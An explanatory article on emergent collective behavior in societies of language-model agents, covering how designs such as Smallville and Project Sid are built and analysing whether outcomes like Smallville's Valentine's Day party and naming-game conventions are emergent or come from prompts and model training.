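# Emergent collective behavior in societies of language-model agents

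## How a society of language-model agents is built

An agent society is a group of AI programs that share an environment, can affect one another and run long enough for patterns to form among them. Each program, or agent, uses a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and to choose its actions. Since 2023, researchers and companies have put groups of agents into simulated towns, into the video game Minecraft and onto the live internet. The groups have ranged from four agents to more than a thousand. Some ran for twenty minutes, and one has run every weekday for more than a year.

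Observers of these runs report that agents spread news, took up trades and voted on laws. It is difficult to judge how much of this the agents worked out among themselves, because before a run starts the designers supply the agents' names, personalities and goals, the rules, a world with certain objects in it, and software that selects what each agent remembers. It therefore helps to know fairly precisely how these societies are built.

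### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own receives a text, the prompt, produces a continuation, and keeps nothing for the next call. To make an agent, a programmer wraps the model in software that calls it repeatedly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a recent textbook, calls this software the harness and describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out any movement or tool call it contains, keeps track of the agent's state, and calls the model again with the result. Papers on agent societies more often use the term agent architecture, which means the memory, the planning steps, the internal prompts and the order in which they run.

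Agents that share one model and one architecture would start out identical, so designers usually give each one a persona prompt, a text that sets its name, traits, occupation or aims. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wrote one paragraph for each of the 25 agents in Smallville, the simulated town that opened this line of work. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. It also names his wife and son, gives his opinion of the man next door, and lists two neighbors he knows of but has not met. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories.

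Other designers write less about each agent or give several agents the same description. In one set of experiments, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a report from the company Altera on agent societies in Minecraft, gave every agent the same list of map coordinates and the same two traits, a preference for working alone and a habit of telling others what it is doing. Agents in the same village also shared a community goal. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used ten roles, including scientist, conflict mediator and resource strategist. The role is written in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. It affects how an agent describes its own function but does not limit what the agent can do.

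Agents need two more parts to form a society: an environment with a common state and a channel of communication. In Smallville, a server records where every agent is and what it is doing, and sends each agent a description of the people and objects within a fixed visual range. If one agent makes espresso, the coffee machine's status changes from "off" to "brewing coffee", and an agent nearby can notice. Smallville's agents talk to whoever is close by. Elsewhere, agents write in a group chat, post on a billboard or leave texts for later arrivals to find. The choice of channel affects how things might spread, since a group chat message reaches everyone at once rather than one listener in a café.

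Words like "notice" and "remember" are shorthand. Park and colleagues also caution that their agents, like animated Disney characters, are believable but lack genuine agency.

### Memory, reflection and planning in Smallville

The central component of the generative agents, as Park and colleagues named them, is the memory stream. It is a list in plain English of everything an agent has perceived or done, and each entry carries the time of its creation and the time of its last use. After a day in the town the list is far too long to paste into a prompt, and the researchers found that a summary of the whole produced bland answers. So before each decision the software picks out a few memories by score:

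score = a · recency + b · importance + c · relevance

In the published version a, b and c all equal 1.

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation, which serves as a query. The model turns the memory and the query into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings, and the software takes the cosine of the angle between them. The software then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them.

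Suppose Isabella, who works at the town's café, is deciding whom to ask for help with party decorations. The three memories below are adapted from Park and colleagues' examples. The numbers are illustrative, and the arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since last use | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella and Maria talked about planning the party | 24 | 0.887 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
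| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 6 | 0.970 → 0.77 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 1.27 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

The conversation about the party ranks first, although it is the oldest of the three memories. If the prompt has room for only two, it omits the memory about the refrigerator, and the model generates Isabella's next action without that information.

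The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 each game hour, so it takes about 138 game hours, or nearly six days, to fall by half. The Smallville run lasted two days, so before rescaling, yesterday's events score almost as high as this morning's. Recency has a strong effect only because of the rescaling, which in the example stretches a difference of 0.11 into a full point. Given the importance prompt, the model rated asking a crush out on a date at 8 and cleaning a room at 2, so the retrieval formula gives romance more weight than housework before any agents have met.

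Reflection condenses many observations into a few general statements. The software adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It gives the model the 100 latest records and asks which three high-level questions they could answer. Each question becomes a retrieval query, and the model draws insights from the retrieved memories, citing the records behind each one. The software stores these insights in the memory stream with the ordinary observations, so later reflections can build on them. Park and colleagues show the benefit by asking Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. Using only raw observations, he chooses Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbor he often passes in the corridor, but when he can also use reflections, he chooses Maria, who shares his interest in research.

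When the researchers asked the model at each moment what Klaus should do next, without a plan, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1. The architecture therefore has the model plan the day in five to eight broad pieces, then divide these into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan is also stored in the memory stream. At every time step the agent perceives its surroundings, and the software asks the model whether the agent should continue with the plan or react. If the agent reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. If the reaction involves another agent, the model also writes their dialogue turn by turn, with each speaker's memories of the other in the prompt.

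Park and colleagues tested which parts of the architecture mattered by removing some of them, a method called ablation. They interviewed the agents under the full architecture and under reduced versions without reflection, planning or any memory at all, and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. Observation, planning and reflection each contributed. But the reduced versions answered from memories that the full architecture had gathered. The researchers did not rerun the town with the reduced versions because the simulations would have diverged too much to compare easily. The test is therefore good evidence about how individual agents answer questions, but it does not show how the town as a whole would have behaved with a simpler architecture.

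### PIANO: many modules, one decision

An agent in a real-time game with human players has to keep acting while it reflects. Altera's architecture for Project Sid, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), therefore runs its modules at the same time instead of in a fixed sequence. Ahn and colleagues describe ten modules, each of which reads from and writes to a shared record called the Agent State. Some are fast, such as reflexes, which run on small neural networks that are not language models. Others, such as the module that generates goals, are slower. Further modules handle memory, speech, game skills, social awareness (interpreting other agents' moods and intentions), and action awareness (comparing an action's intended result with its actual one).

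Running modules concurrently can also make an agent's speech contradict its actions. The report illustrates this with two agents, Abby and Bob. When Bob asks for a pickaxe, Abby's speech module outputs "Sure thing!" while her action module, running independently, sends her off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he does not have, so Abby's error spreads to him. A single model call could produce both speech and action, but Ahn and colleagues argue that this stops working once an agent must also coordinate its gaze, face and limbs.

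Their remedy is a module they call the Cognitive Controller, which alone makes high-level decisions. A bottleneck passes it only selected information from the Agent State. The controller decides on that basis and sends its decision to the other modules, with an especially strong influence on speech. In Abby's case, the controller would decide whether to hand over the pickaxe, and both her speech and her actions would follow from that decision.

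The bottleneck keeps the controller's attention on relevant information. Ahn and colleagues give a second reason for it, which is that it gives system designers "explicit control over information flow". For example, a designer who wants highly sociable agents can make sure that the social module's output always passes through the bottleneck. If agents in a PIANO society then turn out to be attentive to their neighbors, part of the explanation is a setting that the agents didn't choose and that doesn't appear in their persona prompts.

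Smallville's retrieval formula also determines what the model gets to consider. In the later *Emergence World*, Akkil and colleagues give agents more control over this. Each agent has three separate memories (an automatic log of events, a diary it writes itself, and a list of labels for its relations with others) and has to query the log deliberately. The designers still control access to tools. Many of the more than 120 tools work only in one place. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station. The software enforces these restrictions, so an agent cannot get around them by reasoning or insisting.

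### Closed worlds, games and live deployments

In a closed simulation, everything an agent meets comes from the designers, the people running the experiment or other agents. Smallville is a closed simulation, although its users could intervene. They could set a stove on fire by editing its status, or speak to an agent as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the words as an order. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a harsher closed world, a grid in which agents gather food, have limited lifespans, reproduce, and write texts that remain after their authors die.

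A game world adds rules that the experimenters did not write. In Minecraft, a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, and needs a stone pickaxe, a furnace and coal to get the iron one, so the game sets the order in which any group progresses. The game also limits what behavior agents can show. Ahn and colleagues' agents had no vision and little spatial reasoning, and they struggled to build structures together.

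Live deployments put agents among people and real services. In AI Village, a project of the non-profit AI Digest, each agent has a computer with an internet connection and access to a group chat, and the group works towards goals such as organizing an event or selling merchandise. AI Digest says in *How the AI Village works* that it avoids intervening except in cases of technical faults, reasonable confusion about the software, and some large departures from the goal. From April to August 2025, any viewer could also write in the agents' chat, and according to AI Village, viewers helped, distracted and occasionally trolled the agents. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares the project to a field site rather than a controlled experiment, which seems right.

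In two other cases, people are even more closely involved with the agents. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes Moltbook as a social network where agents post, comment and vote while their human owners claim, watch and manage them. In June 2026, participants in Edge Esmeralda, a month-long popup village in Northern California, could each claim a personal agent that read the calendar, negotiated introductions with other people's agents and took part in votes on a community fund. In their advance plan, Edge Esmeralda (2026), the organizers contrasted this with simulated towns because their agents would answer to particular people, who share meals and have to live with the results.

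*Emergence World* doesn't fit neatly into any of these settings because its simulated town has no human inhabitants but does have New York's weather, current news and internet access. Akkil and colleagues accept that these outside influences prevent anyone from cleanly tracing the agents' long-run behavior to a cause inside the simulation.

### The experiments

The table lists the seven projects that supply most of the evidence on agent societies discussed here.

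| Experiment | Year | Agents | Length of run | Underlying models | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 2023 | 25 | 2 game days | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed simulation of a town |
| Project Sid | 2024 | About 30 to 500 in the main group experiments; over 1,000 in trials | 20 minutes to over 4 hours | GPT-4o | Game world (Minecraft) |
| AI Village | 2025 onwards | 4 at the start, 15 in 2026 | Every weekday since 1 April 2025 | Changing mix from several companies | Live, on the internet |
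| TerraLingua | 2026 | Varies with births and deaths | Several runs, over generations of agents | GPT-5.1 in at least one run | Closed simulation on a grid |
| Emergence World | 2026 | 10 in each of 5 worlds | 15 days | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini; one mixed world | Simulated town with live data |
| Moltbook | 2026 | Open membership | No fixed run | No single model | Live social network |
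| California village | 2026 | 239 | 4 weeks | Various, through the OpenRouter service | Live, among residents |

The setup varied within some entries. Project Sid is a set of separate experiments. Its runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server, and agents sometimes stopped responding; Ahn and colleagues analyzed a run with 500 agents instead. AI Village changes while it runs. It started with four agents, according to AI Digest's *Village blog*, and the magazine Shaastra counts fifteen in *How AI agents societies evolve*. AI Digest's timeline shows Grok 4 leaving at the end of October 2025 and GPT-5.1 arriving in November. The California figure comes from Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. Technically minded residents there could also connect an agent they already used.

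What one can conclude from these studies depends heavily on when they were run. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation. Ahn and colleagues found that their agents' progress in Minecraft depended on GPT-4o and that older models could not achieve it. Newer models have since far surpassed both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the succession of models in AI Village gives some idea of how much difference a newer model can make. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* compares two models released after GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches in a chess tournament and built 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8 matches and built 8 exhibits.

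The architectures also reflect the limits of the models available at the time. Smallville needed its retrieval formula partly because its 2023 model could not read an agent's whole memory stream at once, and it needed its planning step because the model otherwise had an agent named Klaus eat lunch repeatedly. An agent forgetting an invitation in Smallville or getting stuck in a loop in Minecraft is therefore weak evidence about agents in 2026. The prompts from those years are still more useful as evidence because they record what the designers asked for.

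## What counts as emergent when designers write the prompts

Park and colleagues call the social behavior in Smallville emergent rather than pre-programmed. Joon Sung Park, the first author, went further in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, saying, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." Yet he and his co-authors had given one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, then reported the party as an example of emergent coordination. Whether his statement is fair depends on what "emergent" means. The word has at least three established meanings, and none quite fits a society whose members start from written prompts.

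### Three established meanings

Philosophers call a phenomenon emergent when it depends on its parts yet seems autonomous from them, as a tornado does from its air and water molecules. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, distinguishes strong emergence from weak emergence. In strong emergence, the whole directly influences its parts in a way that does not come from the parts' own activity. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that working scientists need it.

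His weak version has no such mystery. It applies to a system of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next and external conditions, meaning the starting state plus any later input or accident. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors were alive a moment earlier, and a living cell dies unless two or three of its neighbors were. These rules are enough to make five-cell patterns called "gliders" travel diagonally across the grid, and to make another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grow irregularly and throw off gliders. Bedau knows of no way to find out whether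 the R pentomino grows forever except to run the game.

Weak emergence is a poor criterion for agent societies because almost everything meets it. As far as anyone knows, the only way to learn exactly what a language model will write is to run it, so a single agent's diary entry would count as emergent, and so would the details of a party that the designers had ordered outright. Philosophers disagree about why simulation is needed, but the diary entry would count either way. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions an objection from Wilson (2013) that the need for simulation reflects the limits of our knowledge and not a fact about the system. Bedau holds that even a vastly faster calculator would still have to simulate.

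The definition also ignores whether the designer wrote the behavior into the system. That hardly matters in Conway's game, since his rule mentions cells and neighbors but no gliders. It matters more for Isabella, whose starting memories mention a party.

In management research, *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) treats deliberate and emergent strategy as two ends of a continuum, with real strategies somewhere along it. A company's strategy is deliberate if it came about as its leaders intended, and emergent if it is a pattern in the company's actions that no one intended. In an agent society, the designers take the place of the leaders, and their prompts record at least some of their intentions.

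Defining emergent patterns as those no designer intended gets closer to what people want to know about agent societies, but this definition is also too broad. An unintended pattern may come from a careless phrase in a prompt, or from a habit that each agent would show on its own.

In machine learning, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack, such as solving multi-step arithmetic problems. It is a property of a single model. Ahn and colleagues found that their agents needed GPT-4o to make progress in Minecraft. That finding concerns the model's abilities and could also hold for an agent playing alone.

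### Written, inherited and interactional behavior

Agents' behavior in a run can come from three sources. The first is the written specification, which is everything the designers wrote or built, including the personas, goals, rules, internal prompts, tools and environment, and any interventions during the run. The second is the model's training, which produces inherited behavior that the model shows even without other agents, such as greeting people politely or associating Valentine's Day parties with decorations. The third is interaction between agents, which produces interactional behavior that appears only because agents affect one another.

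A pattern is emergent in the strict sense if it is interactional, meaning that the agents' influence on one another helps produce it, and the written specification does not already call for it. The second condition keeps the absence of intention from Mintzberg and Waters, and the first is an addition to their definition.

Most events mix all three sources, so it's better to classify each feature of an event than the event as a whole. For a party, one can ask separately why it happened, why the guests behaved as they did, and why some agents came and others didn't.

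Agents that run on the same model tend to respond alike to the same text. This can look like coordination, but the requirement of interaction excludes it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, reran the town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. In some runs, every agent read a news article about a swine flu epidemic on the evening before the party. The next day these agents spent an average of 30 minutes in the café, bar, park and shops, compared with 113 minutes in the runs without an article. The average number of conversations in the town fell from 143 to 74.

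Each agent read the article and revised its plan on its own before going to bed. Agents then influenced each other somewhat, since Isabella told customers about her precautions, but most of the drop could have happened without this. An observer might still conclude that the town had developed a norm of social distancing.

### Where the specification hides

Persona prompts are the easiest part of the specification to check, but even they can determine a result in advance. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) has ten agents, including an Isabella Rodriguez who works at Hobbs Cafe, as in *Infected Smallville*. According to her description, she always stops customers from smoking there, so when she does this during a run, she is following her prompt. Evidence of a new norm would have to come from agents whose descriptions lack such a line.

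Agents also have settings that are less visible than their personas. In the public replay of Smallville, the page for Mei Lin, a college professor, lists when she wakes, eats and goes to bed. It also lists her vision radius, attention bandwidth and retention, all set to 8, which limit what she can notice and keep in mind. She has dinner around 5 p.m., when Isabella's party began, so even an ordinary routine could have affected who was free to come.

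Internal prompts can put thoughts into an agent's memory that readers of the results mistake for the agent's own. In the flu runs, Choi and colleagues followed the article with a fixed sentence in which the news reminded the agent of a few neighbors who seemed unwell. Every agent got this sentence, whatever it had seen. In an interview the next evening, Ryan Park, an agent who develops apps, said he had skipped the party partly because some neighbors had been unwell. A reader who didn't know about the prompt could reasonably suspect that a rumor had spread among the agents.

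Error-handling code can have the same effect. Choi and colleagues found that with the original code, the model often gave invalid answers, and the agent then fell back on a hard-coded option such as visiting the park. A crowd in the park might therefore result from these invalid answers. During pilot tests, some agents also tried to arrange meetings on Zoom, which the town did not have. The researchers then restricted agents to talking face to face, which is why news in that town travels through chance encounters.

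The map affects who meets whom. Smallville has one café, and its owner spends most of the day behind the counter. Agents begin with knowledge of their homes, their workplaces and the shops they commonly visit. Park and colleagues' prompt for choosing where an agent goes includes a preference for staying in the current area if the activity is possible there. These design choices make a café owner very well placed to spread news about a party, though none of them is an instruction to do so.

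Interventions during a run are the hardest part of the specification to recover afterwards, because they may not appear in any prompt. In BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, Robert Yang, who led Project Sid, recalls that groups of agents in the Minecraft society fell into endless loops of polite agreement or kept chasing goals they could not reach. He says his team had to add mechanisms to break these cycles so that the society would not collapse.

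Yang doesn't list the mechanisms, but by his account part of the society's stability came from the team, so not all of it should be read as emergent. The loops of agreement fit the strict sense of "emergent" better. Nobody asked for them, and a loop needs at least two agents, even if the politeness comes from training.

### Comparisons that separate the sources

Researchers can read the prompts to see what the designers asked for. To find out how the agents would have behaved without a given line, or without one another, they need to run the society again with that line removed or the agents isolated.

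| Comparison | If the pattern remains | If the pattern disappears or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Run one agent alone, with the same persona and model | Other agents are unnecessary, and the source is the specification or the model | Other agents contribute to it |
| Keep all the agents but remove communication | A common cause, such as the same model, prompt or map, can explain it | It depends on what agents tell one another |
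| Change the wording of a prompt | That wording does not explain it | The written specification contributes to it |
| Swap the model | It is not a quirk of one model | Inherited behavior contributes to it |
| Repeat the run without changes | It is not a fluke | Chance or early events in the run matter |

A researcher who tests an agent alone in a town has to send it a scripted invitation, because no other agent is there to invite it. Removing messages doesn't fully isolate agents, because they can still see and copy one another. Swapping the model is more informative when the pattern changes than when it stays the same, because companies train their models on overlapping text, and any model has probably learned what people do on Valentine's Day.

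Deleting the sentence about Isabella's party would test whether the party depends on it, which it almost certainly does. Rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning instead tests whether the result depends on the particular wording. Choi and colleagues found that, in the original code, the model's yes-or-no answer about whether an agent should start a conversation was overly sensitive to minor variations in the prompt. They replaced it with a score from 0 to 10, which the software turns into a probability, so that a score of 7 gives a 70 percent chance of a conversation. Since news in Smallville travels by conversation, the phrasing of that one question may have affected how far news spread in 2023.

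Repeated runs can provide particularly strong evidence of emergence when their outcomes differ. Suppose several groups of agents have the same prompts and model but settle on different customs. The prompts and model cannot explain the difference, so it must come from chance events that the agents then built on. If every group settles on the same custom, the prompts, the model or the agents' interactions could be responsible.

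Such comparisons were slow and expensive when this research began. Simulating two days in Smallville took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model use. This may partly explain why existing frameworks often don't systematically evaluate how agents organize events, a gap Tian, Mao and colleagues note in *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents*.

### The party in Smallville

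At the start of the run, Park and colleagues put one piece of news in each of two agents' memories. Sam Moore was running for mayor, and Isabella planned to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. The researchers also wrote into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus.

On 13 February, the day before the party, Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the café. Maria agreed to help, and that night she invited Klaus, who accepted. At the grocery store, Sam told Tom about his candidacy, and Tom later discussed Sam's chances with John, who had heard the news from someone else.

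After two game days the researchers interviewed all 25 agents. The number who knew about the party had risen from 1 to 13, and the number who knew about the candidacy from 1 to 8. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in its memory stream where it had learned the news, so none had made it up.

They also asked each agent whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a relationship when both members of a pair said yes. Network density is the share of possible pairs that have such a relationship:

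density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

Here V is the number of agents and E is the number of pairs that know of each other. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so the rise in density from 0.167 to 0.74 was a rise from about 50 pairs to 222. Only 6 of the 453 answers about knowing other agents were invented. However, Sam and Latoya would count as knowing of each other after introducing themselves once in the park, so the rise in density is better evidence that agents met and remembered each other than that they made friends.

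Twelve agents had heard about the party from Isabella or others, and five came. The researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three said they had scheduling conflicts, such as Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest in the party but didn't plan to attend on the day.

The case for calling this emergent can be set out in four steps:

1. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party.
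2. Nobody scripted the invitations or the guest list.
3. The guests came because other agents had told them about it.
4. The party was therefore a product of the agents' interaction that the designers had not written.

Premise 1 is true by construction. Premise 2 also holds, though the map and the conversation prompt made some invitations much more likely than others.

The researchers traced the conversations through which agents heard about the party, so that part of Premise 3 has good support. The premise has less support as an explanation of why agents were at the café. In one of the later flu runs, Isabella postponed the party, and Klaus and Latoya still turned up between 5 and 7 p.m. for other reasons. A run without communication would show how many agents visit the café on an ordinary evening. Park and colleagues' ablations don't provide that number because they compared only interview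 answers.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion in step 4, because they concern how the news spread and who came, while the conclusion is about the party itself. The occasion, place, date and hours were in Isabella's memory before the run began. The seed could also affect the run in more than one way, because the software includes a summary of the agent in the prompt the model uses to plan the agent's day. In a run without the flu article, Choi and colleagues' version of that summary described Isabella as looking forward to the party and continuing to invite people.

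Still, the seeded intention did not force the outcome. Isabella postponed the party in two of three runs after reading about the flu, though that text also came from the researchers.

Isabella's way of carrying out her intention raises a different objection. The model had already learned how such parties go from training text full of people who send invitations, put up decorations and bring a date. An agent with Isabella's persona and no neighbors at all would probably still plan to invite people and decorate, which would be easy to check. The date between Maria and Klaus has an even simpler explanation, since the researchers had supplied the crush and the model only had to add what people with crushes do on Valentine's Day.

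Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests helpfully, made their agents too cooperative. This explains why agents accepted invitations to the party better than it explains attendance, because more than half of those invited stayed away. An agent can accept with one polite reply, but it attends only if the software retrieves the invitation when the model plans the day and the model includes the party in the plan. Turnout in the 2023 simulation therefore depended partly on the memory system. For example, one agent, Tom, remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was not sure whether there was a party.

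### What the reruns add

The original result came from one run of one model. Choi and colleagues' version gives some idea of how well the result holds up. They ran the town three times without a news article, three times with the flu article, and once with an almost identical article about type 2 diabetes, which is not infectious.

| Run | Agents who knew of the party | Agents at the café during party hours, without Isabella |
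|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2023 | 13 | 5 |
| Choi and colleagues, no article | 13, 12, 13 | 8, 6, 8 |
| Choi and colleagues, flu article | 13, 8, 11 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Choi and colleagues, diabetes article | 13 | 7 |

The spread of the news looks robust, since about half the town heard about the party in every run without a flu article. Attendance was somewhat higher than in 2023, but the newer model may not explain all of the difference, because the researchers had also changed the architecture. Besides the new conversation score, they had the model reason step by step before almost every answer and respond in a fixed format.

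The flu runs show that agents could hear about the party without going to it. In the first, 13 agents knew about the party, as many as in the run without an article, but only one came. Changing the text that agents read the night before affected attendance far more than any variation between the ordinary runs did.

The full guest lists printed by Choi and colleagues show that five agents (Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam) came in all three runs without an article. Those runs had 8, 6 and 8 guests. If the guests had been drawn at random from the 24 agents other than Isabella, we would expect fewer than one agent to be on all three lists. Ayesha, Klaus and Sam had no relationship with Isabella when the run began, so their attendance suggests that word spread. But it reached, or at least persuaded, the same agents each time, probably because the designers had given them the same personas,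 addresses and acquaintances in every run.

Much of the guest list appears to follow from the starting conditions, although it had seemed to be the part of the party that the agents settled most freely among themselves. This is based on only three runs, and repeating them with a different model would help show how much the model's interpretation of the personas matters.

That leaves a smaller claim than the usual one. The party's existence comes from the specification, and most of what happened at it comes from the model's training. The spread of the news through unscripted conversations is interactional, and so is the turnout to the extent that it depended on that news. Both are emergent in the strict sense, although the designers did much to determine which way the news would travel. Park's remark that his team designed nothing at a societal level is fair about the invitations but harder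 to defend for the party, because the specification included a social event with a venue and hours.

### Errors that nobody asked for

Mistakes are useful evidence here because the designers did not intend them. The bathroom in Smallville's college dormitory has room for one person, but some agents walked in while another agent was using it. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's knowledge of real dormitory bathrooms, which usually serve several people at once. They suggest fixing the error with a more specific label, "one-person bathroom". Agents also sometimes entered shops after they closed at around 5 p.m., apparently because they had not been clearly told the closing hours.

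Many agents at first had lunch at the café, but some began going to a nearby bar once they had learned about it. Park and colleagues attribute this change, which could easily pass for a new local custom, to the model getting worse at picking a suitable place as agents learned about more of them. If that is right, an agent alone in the town would make the same mistake after discovering the bar.

Isabella's change of interests seems to meet the strict definition more fully than the party does, because no designer wrote it into her persona. Other agents suggested additions to her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These did not fit her character, but she rarely refused, and over time she took on some of the others' interests. When the researchers asked whether she liked English literature, she replied that she was very interested in it. However, the model's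 agreeableness might also explain this answer. An Isabella who had never met another agent might have said the same, and nobody appears to have tested this.

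## Conventions and informal norms

Conventions are easier to study than Isabella's new interest in literature, whose origin researchers cannot tell from a single run of Smallville. They can reduce a convention to a game that takes a few lines to describe, run it hundreds of times, and give the same choice to an agent that has never interacted with another.

### Convention, norm and shared habit

The philosopher David Lewis set out the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). It starts from situations where people want to coordinate and can do so in more than one way, such as by driving on the left or on the right. A regularity in behavior is a convention when almost everyone in the group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead.

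Norms differ from conventions in that people think others ought to follow them. In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), Cristina Bicchieri describes a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. People who jump a queue get told off, for example, while bowing where everyone else shakes hands causes a moment's confusion. Constitutions and tax laws differ from both because they exist as texts whether or not anyone expects compliance.

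Experimenters cannot directly observe what a language model expects, so they identify conventions from behavior. An agent that follows a convention should change its choice when its partners change theirs, whereas a habit that agents share from training does not depend on what their partners do. The hard test for a convention is therefore whether a group settles on an option that its members do not already prefer when asked alone.

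### The naming game

The usual experiment is the naming game, which researchers first used to study how a population could arrive at a shared vocabulary. In the version for language models, it runs as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees a list of possible names in shuffled order and a record of its own last few rounds. It chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
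3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The software adds the round to both records, drops the oldest entry if a record is full, and picks another pair.

No agent sees a tally for the whole group, and none earns anything extra if the whole group agrees.

Suppose four agents can choose between the names Q and M and remember their last three rounds. As a simplification, each plays the name its remembered partners chose most often, and repeats its own last choice if there is a tie. First choices are random.

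| Round | Pair | Choices | What each would play next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Ben | Q, M | Ann M, Ben Q |
| 2 | Cal and Dee | M, M | Ann M, Ben Q, Cal M, Dee M |
| 3 | Ben and Cal | Q, M | Ann M, Ben Q, Cal M, Dee M |
| 4 | Ben and Dee | Q, M | All M |

M takes the lead in round 2 by chance. Ben then meets two agents who play M, so his record holds one Q and two Ms, and he switches to M. Cal and Dee have each met one Q, which only ties with their earlier M, so they stay with M. From then on, every meeting is a match and adds another M to both agents' records. If Cal and Dee had both happened to choose Q, Q would have had the same lead.

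The example works only if the agents remember more than one round. If they remembered only one and copied their last partner, Ben and Cal would have swapped names in round 3, and M would still have led three to one.

### What groups choose and what single agents choose

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play this game with ten letters to choose from and a memory of five rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the groups agreed on one letter, and they did so by population round 15 except with Llama 2, which took longer. The number of interactions in a population round scales with the size of the group. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups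 with all 26 letters to choose from.

The 26-letter groups fail the hard test, because they always settled on A and single agents with an empty memory also overwhelmingly chose A. The model's preference is enough to explain the groups' choice, though an observer who saw only the groups would have reported a convention.

The experiments with only Q and M are much better evidence. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) give the raw counts in the supplement to the paper's preprint. The last two columns come from another experiment, in which the researchers started groups in full agreement and then added committed agents that always played the other letter.

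| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2,435 of 5,000 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,079 of 10,000 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 5,010 of 10,000 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

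Individual Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time, yet every group settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence for such a bias in Claude is weak. Its 40 groups split 26 to 14, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. But Claude's groups are better evidence of convention than Llama 3's, because some settled on M and others on Q under the same prompt.

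The bias towards M comes from how the model responds to a history of past rounds. Llama 3.1 agents repeated a name after a match 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 percent of the time. After one round, an agent has one of four equally likely memories, and its average probability of choosing M across the four is 0.487, which is not statistically different from 0.5. After two rounds, there are eight likely memories, and the average rises to 0.563.

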